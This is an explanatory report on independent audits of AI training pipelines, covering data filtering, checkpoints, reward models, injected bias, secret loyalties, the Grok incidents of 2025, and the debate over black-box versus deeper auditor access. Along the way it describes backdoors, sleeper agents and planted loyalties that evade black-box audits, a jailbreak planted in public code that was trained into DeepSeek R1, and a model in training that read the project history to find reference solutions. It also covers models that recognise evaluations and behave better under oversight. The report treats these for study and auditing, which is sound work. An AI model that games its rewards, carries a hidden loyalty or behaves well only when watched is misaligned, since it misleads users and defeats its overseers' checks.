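# Independent audits of AI training pipelines and code: the access auditors need and what they can detect

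## What an audit of a training pipeline examines

In an audit of an AI training pipeline, people outside a company examine how that company made a model. The pipeline is the sequence of data, code, reward signals and decisions that turns an untrained network into a released model. Auditors may inspect the training data, the programs that filtered it, the scores that favoured some answers over others, saved intermediate versions of the model and records of who decided what. They do this because some properties of a model, such as a deliberate bias, are hard to find by questioning it.

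Few commercial developers let outsiders see much of their training pipelines, so the best public views come from research groups that publish their own. Two recent examples are the pipelines for Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, and Apertus, a pair of language models from the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The leading companies work at a larger scale, but their pipelines have broadly the same main stages.

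### The stages and what each leaves behind

A pipeline starts with text, mostly from crawls of the public web, and much of the early work is discarding it. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that drop pages whose owners have opted out of crawling, strip personal information and remove toxic passages. A classifier, a small model that sorts documents, then keeps the best-rated 10% of web documents in each of a hundred languages. Its ratings depend on the examples used to train it. Small choices in this code can greatly change how much data is kept. For one collection of web pages with images, a strict list of permitted domains would have discarded roughly 96%, while the opt-out rule the team uses for text removes roughly 2%. Auditors can use the source datasets, the filtering scripts, the classifier and its training examples, and the register of licences to find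 out which publishers, languages or subjects a filter reduced, and can ask who wrote the rule.

An auditor who has only the pool of data collected for training can't tell what the model learned from, because the mix used in training can repeat some documents and leave others out. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) publishes both the pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the training mix of about 6 trillion.

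In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token of a document. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions slightly. The first Apertus models were trained this way on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining leaves behind code, configuration files, the scripts that launched the run, a log of the prediction error (the "loss") and the weights.

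The Apertus team discarded its first run of the smaller model, partly because the learning rate was too high and partly because the run had silently left out the English quality-web, mathematics and code portions of the text. The corpus was stored in personal directories with no single list of contents, and the launch scripts included only some of it. Anyone working from the intended recipe rather than the scripts would have described the training data wrongly. Averages can also mislead. In the replacement run, the error on text rose slowly during the first stage while the combined error for text, images and audio stayed level.

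Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An auditor can use them to see when a behaviour appeared. If the developer also recorded the order of the training data, the auditor can see which documents the model processed just before that. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of experimental language models, includes 386 checkpoints and the data order, so anyone can regenerate the data used at any training step. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute (Ai2), helps users find the training passages from which a model may have picked up a particular sequence of words in its output.

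A pretrained network continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. It acquires that behaviour in post-training, the later stages that use example answers and rewards. Post-training is shorter than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days pretraining their larger model and about nine on post-training, though they ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. The discarded attempts are also evidence, because someone used some criterion to choose between them.

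An audit first examines the example answers used to train the model. Apertus, for instance, learned from 3.7 million text conversations, and other developers' models, including Kimi, Qwen, Gemma and MiniMax, wrote part of the reasoning in them. In one imported dataset, the Apertus team found answers that still carried the name of a different model, EuroLLM, and had a pool of models rewrite them. Opinions can presumably pass from one model to another in the same way. By reading the examples, an auditor can check what they teach about politics, commercial products or the developer, and which model wrote them.

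The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer grades them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a sum or a computer program, the scorer can be ordinary code that checks the result. Where no answer key exists, many developers use another model, called a reward model, to score the answers. Xu and colleagues used existing models as judges in a related method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In the larger model's first round, a judge graded answers from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. In the next round, which both models went through, a smaller judge graded only helpfulness. In a final stage for the smaller Apertus model, a judge compared its answers with a published charter of values and wrote suggestions for bringing them closer to it. The wording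 of a judge's instructions can affect every grade it gives, so an auditor would want those instructions, the judge itself and the scores.

A score doesn't show how the model earned it, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging every attempt in full, including each component of its reward. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a model in training on software tasks that reached 48.80% on its validation test, which looked like a decisive improvement. Records of its tool use showed unusual commands for viewing the project's history, which exposed the reference solutions. After the researchers blocked access to the history, the score was 31.04%. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes routine checks of such records. Every one to three days, its developers went through between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 training environments, looking for attempts to read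 the grading files and for suspicious clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also rebuilt the work submitted in the three best sessions from each environment and checked what it did.

Auditors also need to know why people made the decisions they did. The Apertus team dropped the charter stage for its larger model because mathematics scores fell, then found after release that the cause was an inconsistent setting in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. An auditor would find it hard to reconstruct that from the weights. *Interactive Training 2* (2026) describes software that keeps a journal of the changes people or automated controllers make to a run in progress, and of what followed. Most decision records are more ordinary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists approval emails, request tickets, board minutes, logs of computing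 use and interviews among the things a company might offer an auditor. The interviews may matter most. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and who thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

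Deployment adds further components outside the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation. If a conversation has none, Apertus inserts a short default that names the model and the kinds of input it accepts. Commercial services often add output filters, which are separate programs that block or replace certain answers. A company can change either without retraining the model, so an auditor needs dated copies of both, and the logs of the running service, to know what users received. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a deployed system may become misleading within days or weeks.

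### Why the code does not reveal the behaviour

The source code of ordinary software contains the rules the program follows. If a benefits program rejects applicants above a certain income, a patient reader can find the line that sets the threshold. A neural network's code has no such lines, only a description of a long series of multiplications and additions. The model's particular behavior comes from the numbers used in those calculations, called weights, and no person wrote them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* concludes that disclosure rules must therefore require more than a learned model's code to make transparency meaningful.

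The smaller Apertus model has the same architecture before and after its reinforcement learning and preference training, but its score on a standard instruction-following test rises from 80.2 to 89.6. The preference stage also raises its score for adherence to the charter by 22.5 points. Comparing the code that runs the two versions would not explain these changes.

In principle, someone with all the code and data could repeat the training, though they would still have to test the resulting model to learn how it behaves. Ettinger and colleagues put one run of their pipeline at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million at rental prices, for a model much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

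The code is still worth reading, because filters, reward checkers and launch scripts are ordinary software, and a reader can find rules or mistakes in them. At Apertus, a bug in one script removed an entire dataset because of a single flagged sample, but the team caught it before training.

### What makes an examination an audit

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define it similarly, and add that auditing the most advanced developers requires deep access to non-public information. The German Marshall Fund found no settled understanding of the term "algorithmic audit". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology, and "assurance" for examinations of technology and process together.

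People often use the word "audit" for related activities such as capability evaluations and red teaming. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many exam questions it answers correctly. In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful or forbidden behaviour. An auditor may use both, but neither requires a standard for judging the results or information about how the developer made the model.

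Transparency means publishing information for anyone to read, with nobody responsible for checking it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) tracks how much developers disclose about pretraining. One of its indicators credits a developer for releasing code that outsiders can use to train and run the model, even if it differs from the code the developer used internally. An auditor should first establish whether the two match.

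A company's own reviewers know the pipeline better than any outside auditor, and the checks at Apertus and Avalon-M1 were thorough. But the reviewers' employer also wants to ship the model and decides what to publish. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their reviews or sign off early.

There is disagreement about who should set the standard for an audit. Brundage and colleagues allow audits against a company's own policies, as well as against laws and industry practice. The German Marshall Fund calls a check against a firm's own goals an "assessment", a weaker check than an audit, and cites a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance by Google during a period in which several courts had ruled against the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that verifying a trivial claim, such as that a company thought about safety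 before release, has little value. A check against the developer's own statements can be worth having if they are specific enough to be proven false.

An auditor can check a specific claim, such as "We excluded every site that opted out", by sampling documents from the training mix, comparing their addresses with the exclusion list and counting the errors. Financial auditors do comparable work when they test a company's accounts. A claim such as "Nobody has slanted this model" is harder to test because no list exists of the places where a slant might be. The auditor has to search for a slant, much as penetration testers look for any way to break into a computer system, and finding nothing is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. Even checking the exclusion claim depends on the auditor having seen all the relevant datasets and training runs, which Brundage and colleagues call the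 completeness problem. They also warn of an "expectations gap", familiar from finance, in which the public takes a clean audit to mean there was no fraud when the auditors had promised something more modest.

By their account, frontier AI auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in December 2025, and most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Since then, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. As Krywko noted in September, there is still no standard for what a rigorous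 audit entails.

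## What counts as injected bias

Bias is injected when someone with influence over how a model is made deliberately slants it in favour of some person, group or view, and nobody tells users. This covers the system prompt and search tools as well as the weights, since users get their answers from the whole system. If a chatbot leans left only because its training text does, the bias is not injected. A bias that the developer has announced is not injected either, because users can allow for it.

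### Deliberate, undisclosed, favouring someone

A deliberate change to a model can have effects that nobody intended. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from the system prompt in response, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The directive had apparently encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said, "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts." xAI evidently wanted a less cautious chatbot, but nothing public suggests that it wanted these posts. An auditor would count the slant that someone intended as injected bias and record the rest as a side effect.

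A developer can also discover an accidental slant through its own testing and release the model anyway. It seems fair to call the slant deliberate once someone knows about it and decides to keep it. A company that never checked for slant has been careless, which is a different finding.

Disclosure has to be specific. Musk openly wants Grok to challenge what he considers the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), but users can't tell from that which answers xAI has altered, or how. Disclosure also has to be complete. In May 2025 xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Two months later, a retrospective under Grok's name attributed the antisemitic posts partly to the sentence "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison looked for that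 sentence in the published history and didn't find it. He pointed to xAI's manual publishing process, so the omission may have been carelessness. Either way, users didn't know about the instruction, so the definition depends on whether anyone disclosed the slant, not on whether anyone tried to hide it.

Some hidden behaviours benefit someone without slanting the model's answers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, discuss secret triggers with a protective purpose, such as one that unlocks restricted knowledge for users with the right credential. They want researchers to drop the flattering label "positive backdoor" and treat such mechanisms as insecure until rigorous tests show otherwise. An auditor who finds one should report it, but not as bias. Refusals count as bias when they favour someone, as when a model declines only the questions that embarrass its maker. Declining every question about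 elections favours no party.

### Inherited slants, backdoors and tampering

Models can pick up a slant from whatever sources are available. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, describes a study by Hall and Miyazaki of the parties that models recommend to Japanese voters. A model could retrieve pages from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and class them as ordinary news. Letting models search X pushed their recommendations further left, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from American experience. All of this could have happened without anyone at an AI company intending it, but the same recommendations would be injected bias if an engineer had chosen the same sources because of their politics.

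A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The behaviour can serve any purpose, so a backdoor is not always an injected bias. For example, it might make a coding model write insecure programs without favouring any view. An injected bias can also be active in every conversation, without a trigger.

Whether a change counts as tampering depends on who made it and whether they had permission. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", and lists states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents among those who might make them. It gives an example from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's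 safeguards. This was tampering by an outsider, but it did not slant the model towards anyone. A slant that an employee adds without permission is both tampering and injected bias, while one that the chief executive orders is still injected bias even though it may be fully authorised.

An auditor can rely more on a company that has suffered tampering than on one whose leaders ordered the bias. A company that has suffered tampering normally wants the culprit found, and its security logs will help. If its leaders ordered the bias, the people who control the logs have a reason to withhold them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies company leaders and state actors as the greatest concerns, partly because senior executives have direct access to training systems and can bypass monitoring.

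### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosing this. The principal could be a government, a company or one of the developer's own executives. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as directives in a model spec, the developer's published description of how its model should behave. Public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with an overt loyalty, but they can't address one that remains secret.

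Every secret loyalty is an injected bias, but an injected bias doesn't have to serve a principal, meaning a particular person or group. Someone might slant a model against nuclear power simply because they oppose it. A principal makes the auditor's search easier because the number of plausible candidates is limited. The LessWrong essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 if technical insiders are included. There is no comparable list of the views someone might inject.

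Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions along which Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties. *Activation breadth* ranges from a narrow trigger the attacker defined to a model that continually evaluates whether to act. *Action breadth* ranges from a single prespecified action to whatever the model predicts would serve the principal in the circumstances.

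The table places some examples on these two scales. One is a set of test models with a planted loyalty to a particular politician, which Lamerton and Roger (2026) describe in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Another is the LessWrong essay's hypothetical model loyal to Kim Jong Un. The table includes the two Grok cases because of how they looked from outside, though nobody has shown that either involved a secret loyalty.

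| Example | When it activates | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | Narrow: a password appears | Narrow: gives a fixed output |
| Sleeper agent | Narrow: a password appears | Broad: chooses how to help the principal |
| Lamerton and Roger's test models | Fairly narrow: the user holds extreme views that could benefit the politician | Fairly narrow: encourages the user to act on them |
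| Grok 4, July 2025 | Medium: a question asks for its opinion on a contested subject | Narrow: looks up Musk's views |
| Imaginary loyalty to Kim Jong Un | Medium: talk of Korea, nuclear policy or sanctions | Broad: nudges towards Pyongyang's framing |
| Grok, May 2025 | Broad: almost any conversation | Narrow: brings up one political topic |
| Full secret loyalty | Broad: the model watches for opportunities | Broad: chooses how to help the principal |

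A loyalty with narrow activation may never appear during a test. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, auditors who could only converse with the models generally failed to find the loyalty unless told which politician to ask about. A loyalty with broad action has no particular phrase or output to search for, and each favour to the principal may look reasonable by itself. The essay's main concern is loyalties that are broad on at least one of the two scales. A slant with broad activation and a crude, fixed output, like the one in xAI's Grok in May 2025, is the easiest to notice.

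### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about everyday matters on X began to get answers about South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a similar reply to a question about another player's salary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records that Grok also told users its creators had instructed it to accept "white genocide as real and racially motivated". Journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed the claim of genocide. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

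xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, directing it "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever did it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the modification, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports, and promised published prompts, further checks on employees and round-the-clock monitoring.

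By xAI's account, the incident involving Grok's comments on South African race relations meets all three conditions for injected bias. Someone wrote an instruction, users didn't know about it, and it promoted a political claim. The slant arose at deployment, so an audit of the training data would have missed it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out that the company did not name the person responsible, specify the exact change or explain how it got past the approval process. The change could have been politically motivated, the result of a grievance, or an experiment that went wrong. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February of that year (The Decoder, 2025).

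When a user asked what had happened, Grok blamed "some rogue employee at xAI". This answer is poor evidence, because a chatbot can repeat a theory it found online, or make one up, as fluently as it can report its instructions.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions, July 2025

Two months later xAI released Grok 4, and users soon noticed it looking up Musk's opinions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The displayed summary of its reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, and it answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that others saw similar searches on abortion and US immigration.

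Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk, although a hidden instruction had seemed the obvious explanation. The system prompt called for sources representing all parties to a controversy. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok produced a long comparison of the two sides' arguments despite the one-word limit.

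Willison's best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used Musk's opinions to guide its answers. He thought there was a good chance this was unintended. On 15 July xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the model had been trying "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling the model to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

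If that explanation is right, the behaviour came from the trained model combined with its search tool, not from injected bias. The published prompts fit the explanation but can't confirm it. The training examples or the scoring of answers might have rewarded deference to Musk, on purpose or by accident, and xAI did not identify a training stage in its statement. It announced a new instruction as the remedy, which may have suppressed the habit without removing its cause.

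### Biased compared with what?

Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias the least worrying kind of subversion because ordinary evaluations can detect it relatively easily. A strong lean may well be easy to see, but to measure bias an auditor has to decide how an unslanted model would answer, and each of the usual baselines has a weakness.

The developer's published specification is the simplest standard to defend, since the developer can hardly object to its own rules. By this standard, Grok 4 was at fault when it looked up one man's posts, because its instructions asked for sources from all sides. But as with any audit against a company's own policies, the developer can write a slant into the specification, and the audit won't count that slant as injected bias.

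Auditors can instead test for balance by giving the model matching prompts from opposing sides and comparing the answers. This needs no cooperation from the developer, but it assumes that the two sides deserve equal treatment. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports an imbalance, but equal criticism of every leader would be an odd goal if some have behaved much worse than others. The pattern might also reflect how free the press was to criticize each leader.

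Results also depend heavily on the test. In June 2026 the Washington Post found left-leaning bias of varying degrees in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, with ChatGPT leaning left 80% of the time (Wulfsohn, 2026, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*). In October the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to choose a candidate in each of 479 US races, three times per race, with web search on. When the models chose a major-party candidate, 97.4% of GPT-6.1 Sol's picks were Democrats and 91.7% of Grok 4.7's were Republicans (林, 2026, *AI也有政黨傾向？*). The two models can't both be close to the same neutral point, but the comparison doesn't show which one is slanted or whether anyone intended it.

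An earlier checkpoint of the same model can serve as a baseline. Lamerton and Roger use a baseline to define a narrow secret loyalty. When the condition that activates the loyalty is present, the altered model must be measurably more likely than the baseline to give an answer favouring the principal. When the condition is absent, the two models should behave alike. This definition fits the idea of injection well because it is based on a change that some stage of training caused. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Hidden Persuaders* and found that 18 language models preferred the Democratic presidential nominee to the Republican, and that the preference was stronger after instruction tuning, a part of post-training.

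Post-training had therefore shifted those models, but it changes thousands of things at once, so the shift may have been a by-product. The earlier checkpoint may also have its own slant, for example from a filter on the pretraining data, and it can be a noisy baseline. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the activating condition, their smallest loyal model showed the loyalty in 40% of audits, while the same model without the loyalty training gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Keeping the model and changing the politician was a better check. In a separate test on the medium-sized model, the planted loyalty appeared in 18% of answers about the politician it was trained to be loyal to and in 4–8% of answers about four other politicians.

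Public opinion can serve as a baseline too, and Switzerland's frequent referendums allow an unusually direct comparison. *Invisible coalition partner*, a study of language models and Swiss politics, found that every model agreed most with left-wing parties on a standard voter questionnaire, but the same models were closer to the centre and centre-right on actual referendum proposals. Grok and Mistral voted No on 83–94% of proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like a bias against change than an ideology. GPT-5.4 matched the result of 97.9% of the referendums and Grok 60.4%, though a model can also match a past vote because it has learned the result. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle whose opinion should count, since a model used in many countries can't agree with the majority in all of them, and majorities are sometimes wrong on the facts.

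To find injected bias, it is most useful to compare the model with an earlier checkpoint and to compare how it treats similar people or parties, since these comparisons can tie a slant to a particular change. Balance and public opinion are better suited to judging the broader question of whether a model is fair. Auditors should name their baseline before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one that makes the model look biased or unbiased.

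### Proving intent

Even with an agreed baseline, the same behaviour can have a deliberate or an unintended cause. The Republican lean in Convovo's figures for Grok 4.7 could come from xAI's instructions or from what the model found online. When the researchers turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. This suggests that the lean may have come from the search results, but the test changed two things at once and can't settle the matter. Each request also carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. These tokens might contain political instructions or only routine descriptions of the search tool. Asking the model more questions would not reliably show which, but someone at xAI could presumably find out by opening a file.

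Which records bear on intent depends on where the slant arose. For a change to a system prompt, the version history should show the exact wording, the time, the account that made the change and anyone who approved it. That would answer most of what remained unknown about the May 2025 incident, although an account name does not prove who used it, and evidence of motive would have to come from messages or interviews. For Grok 4's interest in Musk, the relevant records are the example answers, the instructions to the models or people who graded its output, and the checkpoints that show when the habit began. Grading instructions that penalised criticism of Musk would seriously undermine xAI's explanation. If a complete set of records contained nothing of the kind, the explanation would become much more credible.

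Instructions to AI systems may become some of the best evidence. The LessWrong essay predicts that anyone planting a secret loyalty will get an automated AI researcher to do the technical work. That person would have to explain the aim in nearly ordinary language, which would create a written statement of intent. Auditors could use it only if the company keeps such conversations and the culprit can't switch off the logging, though an executive might be able to.

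People can also give orders aloud, without leaving a written record. An auditor might still be able to prove that the company knew about the slant if internal test results described it before release and the person who approved the release had received them.

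## Kinds of access and the confidence each can support

What an auditor can establish about a model depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. People who could only talk to Grok, for example, couldn't open the files that might have explained its behaviour. Most of the common terms for kinds of access come from security and software testing, where a tester may or may not be able to look inside the "box". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies these terms to AI and adds one for information about how a developer made and uses a model.

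### Four kinds of access

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as an ordinary chatbot user can. This is enough to run a fixed set of test questions, try to provoke bad behaviour by hand, or run a program that repeatedly alters a prompt and checks the answers. To look for favouritism towards a model's owner, an auditor could ask the same questions about the owner and its competitors and compare the replies.

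*Grey-box access* adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, or some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input). Probabilities can reveal how strongly a model favors an answer, which may not be clear from the answers alone. A model set to give its most likely answer will recommend the same company every time, whether it gives that answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

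*White-box access* gives an auditor the trained network's weights, all its activations and its gradients, along with the ability to retrain it. A gradient measures how the output would shift if a number in the input or the network changed slightly. A search program can use gradients to calculate which input changes would push the model towards a particular answer, instead of trying changes blindly. An auditor can also alter activations directly, search the network for traces of a concept, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) to see whether a suppressed ability returns. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" if the auditor can run all these procedures but can't copy the weights.

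*Outside-the-box access* covers information about how a model was made and is used: source code, training data, settings, documentation, deployment details, internal test results and help from staff. It is separate from white-box access, and an auditor can have one without the other. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has full white-box access to it but may have no record of who chose its training data. An auditor in a reading room might have a complete set of records but no way to query the model. An open-box audit combines access to the model's internals with access to the code, data and records.

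Other writers define these categories differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report for the British defence think tank RUSI, count training data as part of white-box access. So does *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which uses "grey-box" for the logs and system prompts available to a company that deploys someone else's model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues treat it as white-box. A developer could therefore truthfully announce a "white-box audit" in which nobody looked at the training data. Readers can't interpret an audit unless the auditors say exactly what they had access to and what they did with it.

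### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they may miss a failure that occurs only under unusual conditions. Suppose a backdoor responds to one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so an auditor sending a million prompts a day would need about 340,000 years to try them all. Auditors can search more efficiently than this, but black-box methods have still proved unreliable for finding backdoors. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions it can't prove that a model has none.

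Black-box results can mislead. The auditor's choice of questions affects the outcome, and a model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw. For example, if an auditor tested for favouritism using a published list of questions about the owner, a dishonest developer could easily prepare the model for them.

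Black-box tests also reveal little about causes. If a chatbot declines to criticise its owner, the refusal might come from the weights, the system prompt or a separate output filter, and all three can look the same from outside. Asking the model why it refused doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. An auditor who doesn't know the cause can give the developer little beyond a list of bad answers to train against, which may not fix the underlying problem.

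Casper and colleagues then argue that deeper access eases these limits. Their example is a model that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for pandering. An auditor who can also see the model's activations can train a small classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This would be stronger evidence than any number of conversations without pandering, but auditors may rarely get it, because a capable model will usually represent something so plain about a user. A classifier that succeeds doesn't by itself show that the model panders.

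Records are more useful for finding causes. Outside researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. If an auditor knows that a developer hired an unrepresentative group to write example answers, the auditor can test for biases the group might have passed on to the model. Internal evaluation reports show what the developer knew and how it responded.

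The final premise is that developers can grant such access securely, through technical, physical and legal safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors who can see a model's internals, or records of how it was made, can scrutinise it far more closely than auditors who can only query it.

Access to a model's internals may not help auditors find more problems. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting networks are imperfect, that nobody knows how to analyse a large network thoroughly, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. Researchers have since built AuditBench, a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours, to measure how much interpretability tools help. Doubts about these tools apply much less to outside-the-box access, because auditors can read an instruction telling graders to mark down criticism of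 the owner without interpreting a neural network.

### The case for black-box audits

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need black-box access to the finished model more than any other kind. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm, and the same training procedure can also produce many different models. An auditor who has read only the data may therefore suspect that the model is slanted but can't establish it without more direct evidence, such as the finished model's answers.

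Black-box audits also have practical advantages. The developer doesn't have to reveal its methods or data. The auditor can test situations that haven't yet arisen, and needs less technical skill than someone inspecting weights. The same test works on different companies' models and keeps working when a developer changes its pipeline, whereas auditors would have to redesign an audit built around one company's reward code whenever the company replaced that code. The auditor still has to rerun the black-box test on the new model, because the earlier result no longer applies.

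Cen and Alur say that auditors who must cover many systems can't tailor their procedures to each one, and that full access to the pipeline is therefore often unnecessary. Google made a similar argument in its own interest in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for measuring behaviour, but an auditor looking for a rigged filter or reward would want to read the code.

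An earlier draft by Cen and Alur, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, gives black-box audits a statistical form. Let *f* be the model and *g*(*f*) a measure of how far it breaks a rule, so that the model complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. One of their examples, equal treatment of two groups, adapts easily to favouritism. Let *s*(owner) and *s*(rivals) be the average favourability of the model's answers to matching questions about its owner and its rivals, and let η be the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. Then:

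*g*(*f*) = *s*(owner) − *s*(rivals) − η

The auditor first decides how much risk of judging a compliant model non-compliant to accept, then collects answers and tests whether *g*(*f*) is above zero. The auditor must also choose a starting presumption, since a developer presumed compliant has no incentive to supply evidence, while one presumed non-compliant has to supply enough to overturn the presumption. The method makes the standard explicit, but a slant that depends on a rare trigger will barely change an average over the auditor's questions.

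Cen and Alur go too far when they call black-box audit results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. They contrast AI with human recruiters, who can behave better during an audit. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes how a model could do the same, pursuing its own goals but avoiding visible misbehaviour whenever its developers have effective oversight. Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation. A dishonest developer could also send the auditor's queries to a better-behaved version of the model.

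Cen and Alur, replying directly to Casper and colleagues, disagree with them less than the papers' titles suggest. They agree that broader access allows deeper audits but maintain that black-box access is enough to check many properties, such as whether a hiring model selects men and women at similar rates. Black-box audits can't reveal developers' intentions, as Cen and Alur accept, so they can't establish on their own whether somebody deliberately made a model favour its owner. Cen and Alur give the example of a Facebook formula for ranking posts, which gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes and so amplified emotional content. The effect was unintended, and the company took about two years to detect the resulting problems. Someone auditing the training procedure could have seen the weighting and asked for a justification.

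### The risk of leaks

Developers worry that deeper access will let someone steal the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training an advanced commercial model at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying that cost. Hurel and colleagues report that after Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

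Hurel and colleagues rated the security risks of different types of access after consulting 39 experts. They rated permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an outsider could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Every type carried some risk, including black-box access, which lets a rival query a model systematically and train a copy on the answers. They call the ratings indicative, and many of the threats are still hypothetical. An auditor looking for injected bias can do much of the work with read-only access, and can run any retraining experiments on a copy that the developer later deletes.

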